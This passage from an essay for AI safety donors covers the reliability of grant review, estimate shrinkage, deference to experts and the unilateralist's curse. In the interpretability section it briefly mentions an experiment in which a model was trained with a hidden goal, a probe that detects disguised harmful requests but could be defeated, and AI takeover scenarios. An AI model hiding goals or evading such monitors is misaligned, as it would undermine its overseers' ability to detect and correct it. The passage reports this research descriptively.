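This sounds devastating, but the NIH had already funded all 25 applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why that matters. Researchers usually measure agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals:

reliability = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance between reviewers of the same proposal).

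Suppose the first variance is 1 and the second is 2 (invented figures). Reliability is then 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. If someone keeps only the best proposals, which differ less from one another, the first variance might fall to 0.1. Reliability then drops to 0.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.05, although the reviewers are as careful as before.

Erosheva and her co-authors checked this on 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three had 0.61, which is good by one common rule of thumb. But the standard estimate of reliability fell to zero when they kept fewer than the top 69 per cent of applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring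 ones, and more expert pairs agreed no more often.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest of these studies, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The average reliability at each funder was between 0.50 and 0.65. Only 3.1 per cent of the disagreement came from reviewers who consistently differed from the others, so replacing them would reduce it little. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, which the researchers had not expected. Using the reliabilities found for single reviewers in earlier studies, the researchers calculate that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a stricter standard of good reliability.

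Discussion among reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement before and after panels met, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Within panels, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.67. Between panels, it was −0.05 after discussion, so the members of each panel had persuaded one another without getting any closer to the other panels. A donor who hears that a committee was unanimous therefore can't assume that another committee would have agreed with it.

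The evidence closest to AI safety comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference where safety researchers also publish. In 2021 its organisers secretly sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results for the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23.0 per cent. Each accepted about 22.7 per cent of the papers, so committees choosing at random would have disagreed on

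2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 per cent.

One committee rejected about half (50.6 per cent) of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers had run a smaller version in 2014, with 166 papers, and the results were similar. The committees disagreed on 25.9 per cent of the papers, and one rejected 49.5 per cent of those the other accepted. *The Review Lottery* (2026) describes a way to estimate this noise from the ordinary reviews of another conference, ICLR. With three reviewers per committee, the simulation matches the 2021 disagreement rate.

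Still, the reviewers did better than chance. A paper accepted by one committee had a 49.4 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 14.9 per cent for a paper that one committee had rejected. The reviewers were worst at picking out the very best papers. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special attention and agreed on only 3, which was 8 per cent better than chance by the organisers' measure. Authors weren't much better at judging their own work. Their median estimate of the chance of acceptance was about 70 per cent, when about a quarter of papers got in. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

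An AI safety donor judges plans, which is harder than the NeurIPS reviewers' task of judging finished papers. But she can look at a team's past work and call people who have worked with it, while the reviewers did not know who had written the papers. Applications to an AI safety funder may also vary more in quality than applications to the NIH, because many come from people who have never run a project. If so, evaluators might agree more about the applications as a whole, but they will probably still struggle to choose among those on the shortlist.

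### Do better scores lead to better results?

Reviewers could agree because they all made the same mistake, so testing their accuracy requires comparing their scores with what the projects later achieved.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants. Grants whose review scores were one standard deviation worse had 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. The pattern held after the analysts controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers seem to have noticed something that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

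Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better (low scores are good), because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If you took one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, and picked the one with the better score, you would get the more cited grant about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

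These findings are compatible, partly because a difference in averages can be real but of little use for picking individual grants. In the second analysis, each extra percentile point went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so grants ten points apart differed by about 96 citations on average. That difference is easy to detect across a hundred thousand grants. But grants with the same score commonly differed by several hundred citations, so the worse-rated of two applications could easily end up with more.

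The first analysis also included grants that had scored worse than the 40th percentile, and results are easier to predict when some of the projects are weak. *Alternative models* suggests that reviewers can identify the top 2 per cent and the poor performers, but cannot sort the applications in between. It also mentions a less flattering explanation for the top 2 per cent, which is that a researcher's fame attracts both good scores and citations.

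Both analyses cover only grants that the NIH funded, so neither can show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. Both also measure success mostly by publications and citations. AI safety donors want to reduce harm, and there is no good estimate of how closely citations track that. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to AI safety, but ranking a shortlist is probably difficult there too, since evaluators have less experience of which projects work out and no better way to measure success.

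Fang and his co-authors suggest that the NIH could identify the top fifth of applications and choose among them by lottery. Similarly, a donor with a shortlist of five sound projects could divide her money between them, or choose by something easier to find out, such as which team will have to lay people off without her money. She loses little by doing this if the five are about equally good, and a great deal if one of them will do a hundred times as much good as the others, but the evidence gives her little reason to think that she can spot that one.

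### What became of one fund's grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined the results of grants made in November 2018 and April 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety and other work meant to improve the long-term future. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grantees and $875,150 for the April round, and explains that the fund's managers used both independent voting and discussion to choose. Sempere excluded five grants because of perceived conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how they had turned out.

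| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent), which received 41 per cent of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with unknown outcomes had also done well, the 48 per cent would rise to 74 per cent. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is lower than his own count. He found that rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk, since a funder that looks for rare, large successes should expect many failures.

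He spent little time on each grant, mostly searching the internet without contacting the grantees. When he did follow up, some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so finding nothing online was weak evidence that a grant had failed. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow "as successful as expected", relying largely on the organiser's own account because, as a non-Russian, he found the grant hard to evaluate.

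A project could be rated highly without having made the world safer. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and the average audience for his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant "more successful than expected", but noted that its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he could not measure.

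The review is also a poor test of the fund's foresight. A fund that chose at random from a strong set of applicants might have had the same results, and nobody can rule that out without following the rejected applicants or checking whether the managers' favourites did better than the grants they were unsure about. The fund's staff and approach had also changed by 2021. Sempere's most useful observation for a donor may be that grantees seemed to do much better when they had already done the kind of work they proposed. This is a rough pattern in 23 grants, but a donor can check an applicant's past work before she gives.

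### An expert changes his mind

Prediction is hard even for specialists who work on a question full time. By 2025 Nanda led a team at Google DeepMind working on mechanistic interpretability, which uses the numbers inside an AI model to work out how it produces its answers. He had helped the field grow from a handful of people to perhaps hundreds. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he explained what he had got wrong.

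Four or five years earlier, he had thought that researchers might come to understand everything important that happens inside a model. He had some reason to think so, because he had worked out how a small model did modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by studying the numbers inside it. He knew the larger ambition might well fail, but thought the chance of success was big enough to justify trying.

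By 2025 he no longer saw a realistic way to understand a large model well enough to guarantee that it isn't deceiving anyone, and he did not expect any other approach to guarantee this either. But he thought the field had already produced useful tools and would produce more. He had gone from seeing a low chance of something enormous to seeing "a high chance this is a medium big deal".

This need not make the field worth less money to a donor. Suppose she had given interpretability a 5 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good, and now gives it a 50 per cent chance of doing 10 (again, invented numbers). The expected value is 5 units either way, but she should probably fund different projects. A group that tries to explain every part of a model made more sense under her old view, and she might now prefer one that improves probes, which are simple statistical tests for whether a model is representing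 a particular thing, such as the fact that a request is harmful. Probes are much older than the field, and Nanda calls them boring, but they work and take little enough computing power to run all the time.

Nanda also described some evidence for more elaborate interpretability tools. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The winning team had a sparse autoencoder, which is one of these tools. So a donor who hears only that he has "changed his mind about interpretability" has learned very little. She needs to know which step he changed his mind about, which in this case was whether researchers can understand a model completely.

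He also claims less about the later steps than many grant applicants do. He told the interviewer that predicting the future is hard, and that he is most convinced by the general argument that people are probably safer if they understand something that could be dangerous. He can describe several ways interpretability might help, such as testing a model before release or investigating an incident, but his support for the work doesn't depend on any one of them.

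### Why the feedback is so poor

Because researchers had spent years trying one step on real models, Nanda could learn that it was failing. Nobody can test that way whether interpretability has prevented a catastrophe, because none has happened, and none might have happened even without interpretability.

Some invented numbers show how little a donor learns from the absence of disaster. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening over some period, and a successful project would cut that to 9.9 per cent. That would be an enormous achievement for one project. The donor starts out thinking it equally likely that the project succeeded or did nothing. If the period passes safely, she should raise her estimate that it succeeded to

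0.901 ÷ (0.901 + 0.900) = 50.03 per cent.

She has waited through the whole period and learned almost nothing.

A donor therefore has to rely on intermediate results, which can mislead even when they are accurate. In one experiment, Nanda and his colleagues tested whether a probe could detect harmful requests to a model, even when users had disguised them to get round the model's safeguards. When his interviewer cited a detection rate of 99.9 per cent, Nanda replied that the figure was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probe detected whether the model recognised a harmful request, not whether the model intended harm. People had also had little chance to try to defeat such probes, as they surely would if a company used them to block requests. A donor who put 0.999 into her calculation as the chance that the monitor works would be badly wrong.

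A project can do harm while its intermediate results improve. If a tool gives false reassurance, as the agent tests might, a company's decision to adopt it looks like success until something goes wrong. Even then, investigators may blame the model, the company or a rushed release, and never examine the tool. Medical funders face some of these problems too, but they can eventually count how many patients recovered.

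Like founders, funders get decent feedback only on the early steps. So when someone who has funded twenty research groups gives an overall probability of success, it is worth asking separately how likely the team is to finish its work and how likely the finished work is to reduce risk.

### Why the winner tends to disappoint

Suppose a donor's estimates are noisy, but too high as often as they are too low. She still can't take them at face value if she uses them to choose between projects.

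Suppose ten projects are each worth 1 unit per dollar, and a donor's estimates of their value have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of her ten estimates will average about 2.5. She funds that project expecting about 2.5 units per dollar, but gets 1. Her estimates aren't systematically too high, but by choosing the highest she tends to choose a project she has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a decision analysis paper, and recommended correcting estimates before comparing them.

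The curse is worse when some estimates are rougher than others. A new research idea can look a hundred times better than it is, but a training programme with five years of records can't, because a donor can check the estimate against the records. So when she ranks a mixed list by estimated value, the rough estimates tend to collect at the top and the bottom, and she only looks at the top. Considering more projects makes this worse, since each one is another chance for a large error.

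### Shrinking an estimate

The remedy is the correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for forecasts. The donor starts from a prior, the average value of projects of this kind, and moves only a fraction r of the way towards her estimate. Here r is the reliability of her estimates:

r = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors).

If true values and errors each follow a bell curve, and the errors are independent of the true values, the correction gives exactly the average value she should expect after seeing her estimate.

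As an invented example, suppose a project has a prior of 1, an estimate of 10 and a reliability of 0.3. Its corrected value is 1 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 3.7, which is still much better than average but nearly two-thirds below the estimate. A second project with the same prior has an estimate of only 6, but the donor has better evidence for it, so the reliability is 0.8. Its corrected value is 1 + 0.8 × (6 − 1) = 5, which puts it ahead of the first project.

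Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this kind of correction in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). He objected to favouring a charity because a rough calculation gives it an extremely high value per dollar. If the calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, he thought, it should hardly change the estimate of anyone who already had a sensible view of how much good charities usually do.

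An extreme estimate may need to get less weight than a moderate one. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the typical error of an estimate is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 1 then gives a corrected value of 0.5, and an estimate of 10 gives about 0.1.

Donors can't easily know what reliability to use. Using the 0.34 for a single NIH reviewer would reduce the estimate of 10 to about 4.1, and using the 0.61 for the average of three reviewers would reduce it to about 6.5. But those figures measure how far reviewers agree, so they are too high if reviewers make the same mistakes. On a shortlist, the right figure may be far lower. If a donor's estimates tracked the value of shortlisted projects only as well as NIH scores tracked citations in the top fifth, r would be about 0.01, the corrected value would be 1.09, and she would do about as well choosing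 at random. An expert's estimate needs the same correction, using a reliability based on the expert's track record.

Donors can also dispute the prior. Under a bell curve, it is nearly impossible for any project to be hundreds of times better than average, but some donors give to AI safety because they think a few projects are. They can reasonably use a prior with a longer upper tail, which gives an extreme estimate more weight if the evidence for it is good. They still need to make some correction, because rough estimates have long tails too, especially when they come from multiplying several guesses. If one guess is three times too high and another is two times too high, their product is six times too high.

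For such products, it makes more sense to shrink the ratio of the estimate to the prior than the difference between them. The donor with the agent tests estimated a 0.021 chance of changing a release decision. Suppose she looks up earlier testing projects and decides that 0.005 is more typical for a grant of this size. Her estimate is 4.2 times the prior. If its reliability is 0.3, she raises that ratio to the power of 0.3, which gives about 1.54, and her corrected chance is 0.005 × 1.54, or about 0.0077. The cost of a changed decision rises from $24 million to about $65 million. That is above her limit of $45 million, so she should now turn the team down, unless she can find enough evidence to raise her estimate's reliability to about 0.56.

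## When is a donor better off trusting someone else's judgement?

The donor with the agent tests can't justify the gift until she has a more reliable estimate. She could investigate further, or she could ask somebody whose estimates are already better than hers and act on the answer. The argument for asking has four premises:

1. Somebody else knows more than she does about whether the project will work.
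2. She can tell who that is.
3. That person wants the gift to achieve what she wants it to achieve.
4. Acting on the advice costs her less than working out an equally good answer.

Somebody nearly always knows more about an AI safety project than a donor does, but knowledge doesn't guarantee good predictions. NIH reviewers know a great deal about medicine and still struggle to rank shortlisted grant applications. Still, an adviser only has to predict better than the donor, and someone who has read two hundred applications probably does. That adviser may be much better at predicting whether a project's tests of AI agents will work, but no better at predicting whether an executive would delay a launch because of them.

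Telling who knows more is harder, because a donor who can't judge a monitor can't easily judge the people who evaluate them either. Manifund is a platform that gives regrantors a budget to spend at their own discretion. In a comment on *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, it recommended its AI safety programme, especially for donors who have no strong inside view of the organisations but trust its regrantors. A donor with no view of the organisations may have no view of the regrantors either, in which case she is trusting Manifund.

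A donor and her adviser can have different aims even when the adviser is right about the facts. A grantmaker might correctly predict that a project will train twenty good researchers, and recommend it because he wants more researchers. If the donor wants fewer dangerous releases in the next two years, she can use his forecast but not his recommendation. She can partly avoid the problem by asking him about the steps in her theory of change, such as whether a company will adopt a project's tests, and deciding for herself whether that result is worth paying for.

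Asking for advice is usually quick. An email takes ten minutes, while Dickens spent an hour or two on each organisation he reviewed. Deferring saves less time when the donor already works in the field, or when checking the adviser would take as long as checking the project.

### A vote among five researchers

Nanda suggests two simple ways to defer, both of which start with a list of the five alignment researchers you consider the smartest and most respected. On any question, you could go with the majority, or you could pick one of the five at random and believe everything they believe. He thinks neither method is great, but predicts that both would get closer to the truth than the vast majority of inside views. He points out that many people hold inside views that contradict one another, yet each finds their own compelling, so a view can feel true even when it is wrong.

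Nanda gives no data for this prediction. Shah objected that the main reason to form inside views is that they help people do better research. That is a good reason for a researcher, but it matters little for a donor who does no research.

The majority has an advantage over the random pick, and a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 shows how large it can be. Suppose five judges each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

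10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

If five judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time. With more judges, the figure approaches 100 per cent. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers the figure further.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) lists uncorrelated errors among the theorem's conditions. AI safety researchers' errors are probably correlated, because many of them have read the same essays, trained in the same programmes and worked in the same few offices. Suppose that judges answer half of all questions by repeating what they learned from one shared source, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and answer the other half independently.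 The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of judges | All errors independent | Shared source decides half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 64% |
| 25 | 85% | 72% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |

The shared source removes half the benefit of the vote, and adding more judges cannot raise the figure above 80 per cent. If the source decided every question, the vote would be worth no more than one opinion. A donor who consults five researchers should therefore ask each how they reached their view. If four of them cite the same report, she should count the five answers as roughly two opinions.

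### How much weight to give an expert

Many of a donor's questions have a number for an answer, and she needs a way to combine her own number with an expert's. Suppose that neither of them tends to guess too high or too low. Call the typical size of the donor's error *d*, the typical size of the expert's error *e*, and the correlation between their errors ρ. The most accurate combination gives the donor's estimate a weight of

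w = (e² − ρde) ÷ (d² + e² − 2ρde),

and gives the expert's estimate the rest.

If the donor's errors are twice as large as the expert's and independent of them, then d = 2, e = 1 and ρ = 0. Her estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. If she thinks the agent tests will take 20 months to build and the expert thinks 10, their best joint estimate is 12. Its typical error is 0.89, compared with 1 for the expert alone, so her view improves the answer only a little, even though it is fully independent. If she had split the difference and said 15 months, the typical error would have been 1.12, which is worse than if she had ignored her own estimate.

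With a correlation of 0.5, the top of the fraction becomes 1 − 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0, so her estimate gets no weight. A donor who builds her view from the expert's own writings can have this correlation. She repeats all of his mistakes and adds some by misunderstanding him. If the mistakes she adds are independent of his and make her total error twice his, the correlation is exactly 0.5. Any difference between her number and his then comes entirely from her own mistakes, even if she has spent a month reading and can explain every step. What she learned will still help her notice when news affects the project.

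(Above 0.5, the formula gives her a negative weight, meaning that she should move away from her own estimate. No donor should try this, because nobody knows these correlations precisely enough.)

The donor's view deserves some weight only if she has evidence that the expert doesn't. If she emails the safety staff at three companies and he never has, her errors about adoption will be less correlated with his. She may even be the better judge of some steps. When judging whether an adviser can change a bill, for example, the former legislative staffer might make errors half as large as an AI researcher's. If their errors are independent, her view should get a weight of 1 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 0.8, on that step.

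A donor rarely knows *d* and *e*, so she has to guess them from how well she and the expert have done on earlier questions. The combined estimate also needs shrinking, like any other estimate, because both people can be too excited about a new idea.

### Lewis's case for modesty

Most people give their own opinion extra weight because they can see the reasons for it. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that they should almost never do this. Lewis thinks people's own convictions should count for no more than those of one epistemic peer, meaning another person who is equally likely to be right.

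Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. Adam is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. They have told each other all their reasons and still disagree. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees but knows that Adam and Beatrice are equally skilled, should say 60 per cent because he has no reason to favour either. Lewis thinks that Adam should say 60 per cent as well. Adam may protest that the shape of the leaves convinces him, but his 80 per cent already takes the leaves into account, so he would be counting them twice if he favoured his own figure because of them.

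The weighting formula gives the same answer as Lewis here. When two people's errors are the same size, each person gets a weight of one half, however correlated those errors are, unless the correlation is perfect. The formula also matches his view of experts. He compares an ordinary person's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and says that once you have read the clock, the sundial adds almost nothing.

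Lewis also argues that averaging more people's guesses reduces error. If the guesses scatter independently around the truth, the average of ten has about a third of the error of one, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. Correlation limits this benefit too. If experts' errors correlate at 0.5, five experts are only as good as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is better than two independent ones. Lewis accepts that people's opinions are often not independent, and that working out how much they depend on one another can become very complicated.

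A donor who wants to overrule the experts usually has an explanation for why they are wrong. Lewis's response is to ask, "How are you better?" If she suspects that grantmakers favour people they know, she may favour her own friends too, and the grantmakers have at least read the applications. If she thinks she knows something they don't, Lewis would have her tell them and see whether they change their minds. For example, before funding a team that a grantmaker turned down, she could send him the fact she thinks he missed. If he already knew it and it made no difference to him, she should give it less weight.

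Many philosophers object to modesty in principle, arguing that a person who doesn't regard her own standards as among the best available to her is incoherent or distrusts herself in a damaging way. Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that modesty is nevertheless permissible when people with limited abilities work together, as juries do. Lewis also admits that a consistently modest person should probably give up his view, because only a minority of the experts on disagreement accept anything like it. He proposes being modest about everything except modesty, which he concedes is inelegant.

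The practical difficulty is deciding which experts to ask. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, but the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. An AI researcher and a legislator's chief of staff might likewise disagree about whether placing engineers as advisers is useful. To decide which of them has the relevant expertise, the donor needs something close to an inside view.

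Lewis's suggestion to work out for yourself which considerations bear on a question and how they connect, but defer to others on how much each one counts, suits donors well. The donor with the agent tests could keep her own theory of change, have her advisers check that no step is missing, and then ask a different person for the probability of each step.

In an EA Forum comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a reader described testing a milder kind of modesty in an unpublished simulation. People guess a cow's weight one after another, and each guess blends the person's own observation with the crowd's average so far. Individuals mostly did best when the crowd's average made up about 78 per cent of everyone's guess. The reader warned that the result depends on the model's assumptions.

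### Yudkowsky's reply

*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known case against modesty. It argues against more than the strong version of modesty that Lewis defends. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one reader worried that people would think the book was only about that version.

Yudkowsky thinks that modest people ignore evidence about themselves. They judge their own reliability by how reliable people who trust their own judgement are on average, even if they know a good deal about how they themselves reason and how often they have been right. He compares this to someone who is awake and decides that she may well be asleep, because people who are dreaming usually think they are awake.

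In *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of the book, he describes trusting doctors too little on one occasion and too much on another. When his girlfriend had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of colour, he feared brain damage and couldn't understand why the emergency room staff were so calm. She was having a migraine, and he assumes every nurse there knew it. Another time, a dermatologist diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and prescribed a cream that didn't cure it. Eight years later he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered an antifungal shampoo from Thailand, and largely got rid of the problem. He concludes that doctors vary so much in how they compare with what he can find online that he has to check each time.

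He mainly argues that finding the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less effort than becoming one, just as picking the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race is easier than winning it. He doesn't claim that amateurs can often beat experts at their own work. He judged that the Bank of Japan had the wrong policy because he found the economist Scott Sumner's arguments persuasive, and he didn't invent a policy of his own. He expects a person to improve on the world's knowledge of a subject perhaps twice in a lifetime, after years of work. About once a year, she might combine other people's neglected ideas into something that works better for her than the standard option. She can pick a side in an expert dispute much more often, provided she can follow the arguments.

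By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the donor could side with one of two grantmakers who disagree about the agent tests if she has followed their arguments and one of them has the better reasons. He would be much more sceptical if she claimed to have found a kind of project that every grantmaker had overlooked. She would need to explain why they had overlooked it, and "I am cleverer than they are" is a poor explanation. Incentives or rules would be a better one. For example, US private foundations are not allowed to pay for election campaigns, so a foundation's failure to fund one is no evidence of whether it would do good.

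In the discussion of his essay, Lewis replied that Yudkowsky's argument requires both that experts do worse than a reasonable outsider would in a fair number of cases, and that outsiders can reliably recognise these cases. Lewis thought it implausible that experts do this badly in as many fields as Yudkowsky's circle supposes. He also thought the circle had a poor record, with one big success (its early concern about AI) and little else. He found the book's examples weak, because Yudkowsky got his argument about Japan from a recognised authority and tried his medical treatment on one person. Another commenter said Lewis's low opinion of the circle's work didn't match what he had heard from physicists. Neither side had a proper count of successes and failures.

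No one seems to have kept such a count for donors either. It would compare the projects that donors funded against grantmakers' advice with the projects that the grantmakers preferred. Until someone does this, a donor can keep her own record. When she and an adviser disagree about something that can be checked later, she can write down both predictions and see who was right. After ten or twenty such disagreements, she will have some evidence about *d* and *e*.

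She also has more freedom than either writer's argument suggests, because she can fund an idea she thinks is probably wrong if it would do a great deal of good if right. Lewis says that the best contrarians he knows of, like venture capitalists, are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. But before funding an unusual idea, she should find out why the experts declined it. If they think it is unlikely to work but would be valuable if it did, she may agree with them and still give. If they think it would do little good even if it worked, she also needs a reason to reject that judgement.

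### How far the experts disagree

A donor who defers to a consensus or picks a side needs to know what the experts in the field think. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports conversations that an interviewer for the research organisation FAR AI had with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer as far as possible from their own understanding, without deferring to others, so their answers are close to independent impressions.

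Seven of them thought that the first AI to match humans at almost all paid mental work would be roughly a scaled-up version of the language models of the time, such as GPT-4, while four thought it would be quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the field's standard story of catastrophe, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Four expected a very fast jump from AI that can do AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and one thought this unlikely.

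The interviews covered different topics, so someone who wasn't counted as holding a view didn't necessarily disagree with it. Nobody from MIRI was interviewed, and all the interviewees already took existential risk from AI seriously. Some of them have probably changed their minds since, especially about language models. A donor can use the counts to see how divided a small group was at the time, but not to learn what the field thinks in 2026.

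They do show how unstable a vote among five can be. Of the eleven people who took a side on whether human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, seven said yes and four said no. A donor who picked five of the eleven at random and went with the majority would have got a "no" about one time in five, so two donors following Nanda's rule could have reached opposite answers.

The experts disagreed most when asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, which was the question closest to a donor's decision. Some said the movement had sped up the race between the leading AI companies by supporting them. Others said it had called for an unhelpful pause in AI development, or had long ignored policy. A donor deciding whether to give to PauseAI US might hear from one expert that it is correcting the movement's worst mistake, and from another that its work is itself a mistake.

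Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer when a field is divided. This gives a donor reason to avoid projects that do good only if one side is right, or to split her money between projects that depend on different sides being right. She can still defer on narrower questions, because experts who disagree about whether AI will try to take over may agree about whether a particular team writes good software.

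### When one donor is enough

An optimistic donor who acts on her own view can also cause harm that everyone else saw coming. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each act alone and the most optimistic of them decides for everybody.

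Their model has N people who all want to do good. Each estimates the value of a project with an independent error, and goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. If the true value is V, which is negative, and F(x) is the chance that an error is less than x, then

chance that at least one person goes ahead = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose a project has a true value of −1, and each donor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single donor has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly funding it. With four donors, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent. With ten, it is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82 per cent, even though none of them is selfish or biased and the average of their ten estimates would probably be well below zero.

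The donors could prevent this by sharing what they know and deciding together. Where that is impractical, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person ask what the project would be worth if she were the most optimistic of the group, since her decision only matters if nobody else goes ahead. This in effect raises her bar for going ahead. If the true values of projects average zero and vary about as much as people's errors, the best bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

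When many donors are looking, a higher bar rarely stops a good project from being funded. If all ten donors required an estimate above 1, the chance that at least one of them funds the project worth −1 would fall from 82 per cent to 21 per cent, while a project worth +1 would still have a 99.9 per cent chance of being funded. Correlated errors make the curse milder, although they make Condorcet's vote less reliable. If all ten donors made exactly the same error, the chance of funding the bad project would be 16 per cent even without the higher bar, the same as for a single donor.

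The curse matters only for projects that can do harm, and many failed grants only waste money. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* accepted that many independent funders could let more harmful projects through, but expected the risk to vary with the cause and the type of project. A donor can worry less about a study that may find nothing than about lobbying that could turn a political party against AI safety or agent tests that might falsely reassure people.

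Some people in the field fear that new donors will make the problem worse. In *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript*, a commenter playing devil's advocate was "particularly scared" of entrepreneurs who would bring their usual appetite for risk and ignore the possible harm. The commenter also noted that funders can already ask one another about projects they think others may have rejected.

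*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history doesn't clearly support a general rule of conformity. Because the model assumes the project is bad, it can't show how often the lone enthusiast is right. If grantmakers are too cautious, or all make the same mistake, a good project may depend on one donor who disagrees with them.

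The donor needs to know why nobody else has funded the project. If four funders studied the agent tests and declined because they feared the tests would give false reassurance, she should assume that she may be too optimistic, and give only if she has a good answer to that fear. If they declined because the team applied too late, or if nobody else has looked at the project, the lack of other funding is almost no evidence of its quality. She can ask the team which funders turned it down, and then ask those funders why.

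### Donors who own shares in AI companies

A person who works for an AI company often knows more about AI than other donors do, but has a financial incentive to misjudge some projects. This will affect a lot of money. KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. If part of this goes to AI safety, some will be available to groups that test the companies' models, advise governments on regulating them or campaign to stop them.

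The direct financial motive is tiny for most employees. Suppose an employee owns $5 million in shares and is considering giving $50,000 to a group that campaigns for a strict law. If the gift raises the chance of the law passing by one in ten thousand, and the law would halve the share price, the gift costs her an expected 0.0001 × 0.5 × $5 million = $250 in share value (all these figures are invented). A founder with $5 billion in shares would lose an expected $250,000 by making the same gift, five times the amount given. A pledge to give the shares away doesn't remove the conflict, because a lower share price would leave less money for every cause the founder cares about.

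Critics worry more about what such donors do together. They argue that employees form their idea of AI safety among colleagues who think their company is on the whole good for the world. A group whose tests help the company release its models more safely therefore looks sensible to them, while a group that wants the company to stop looks extreme. If thousands of employees give accordingly, only the groups their employer finds acceptable will grow, even if nobody is dishonest or gives instructions. Groups that depend on this money may also soften their criticism before anyone asks them to.

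Averaging many opinions cancels errors only if the errors are independent, and colleagues who share an employer, a set of friends and a financial interest are likely to err in the same direction. An employee who defers to the colleagues she most respects on whether to fund her company's critics therefore gets several estimates with much the same error. For the same reason, an outsider should not treat fifty donors from one company as fifty independent endorsements.

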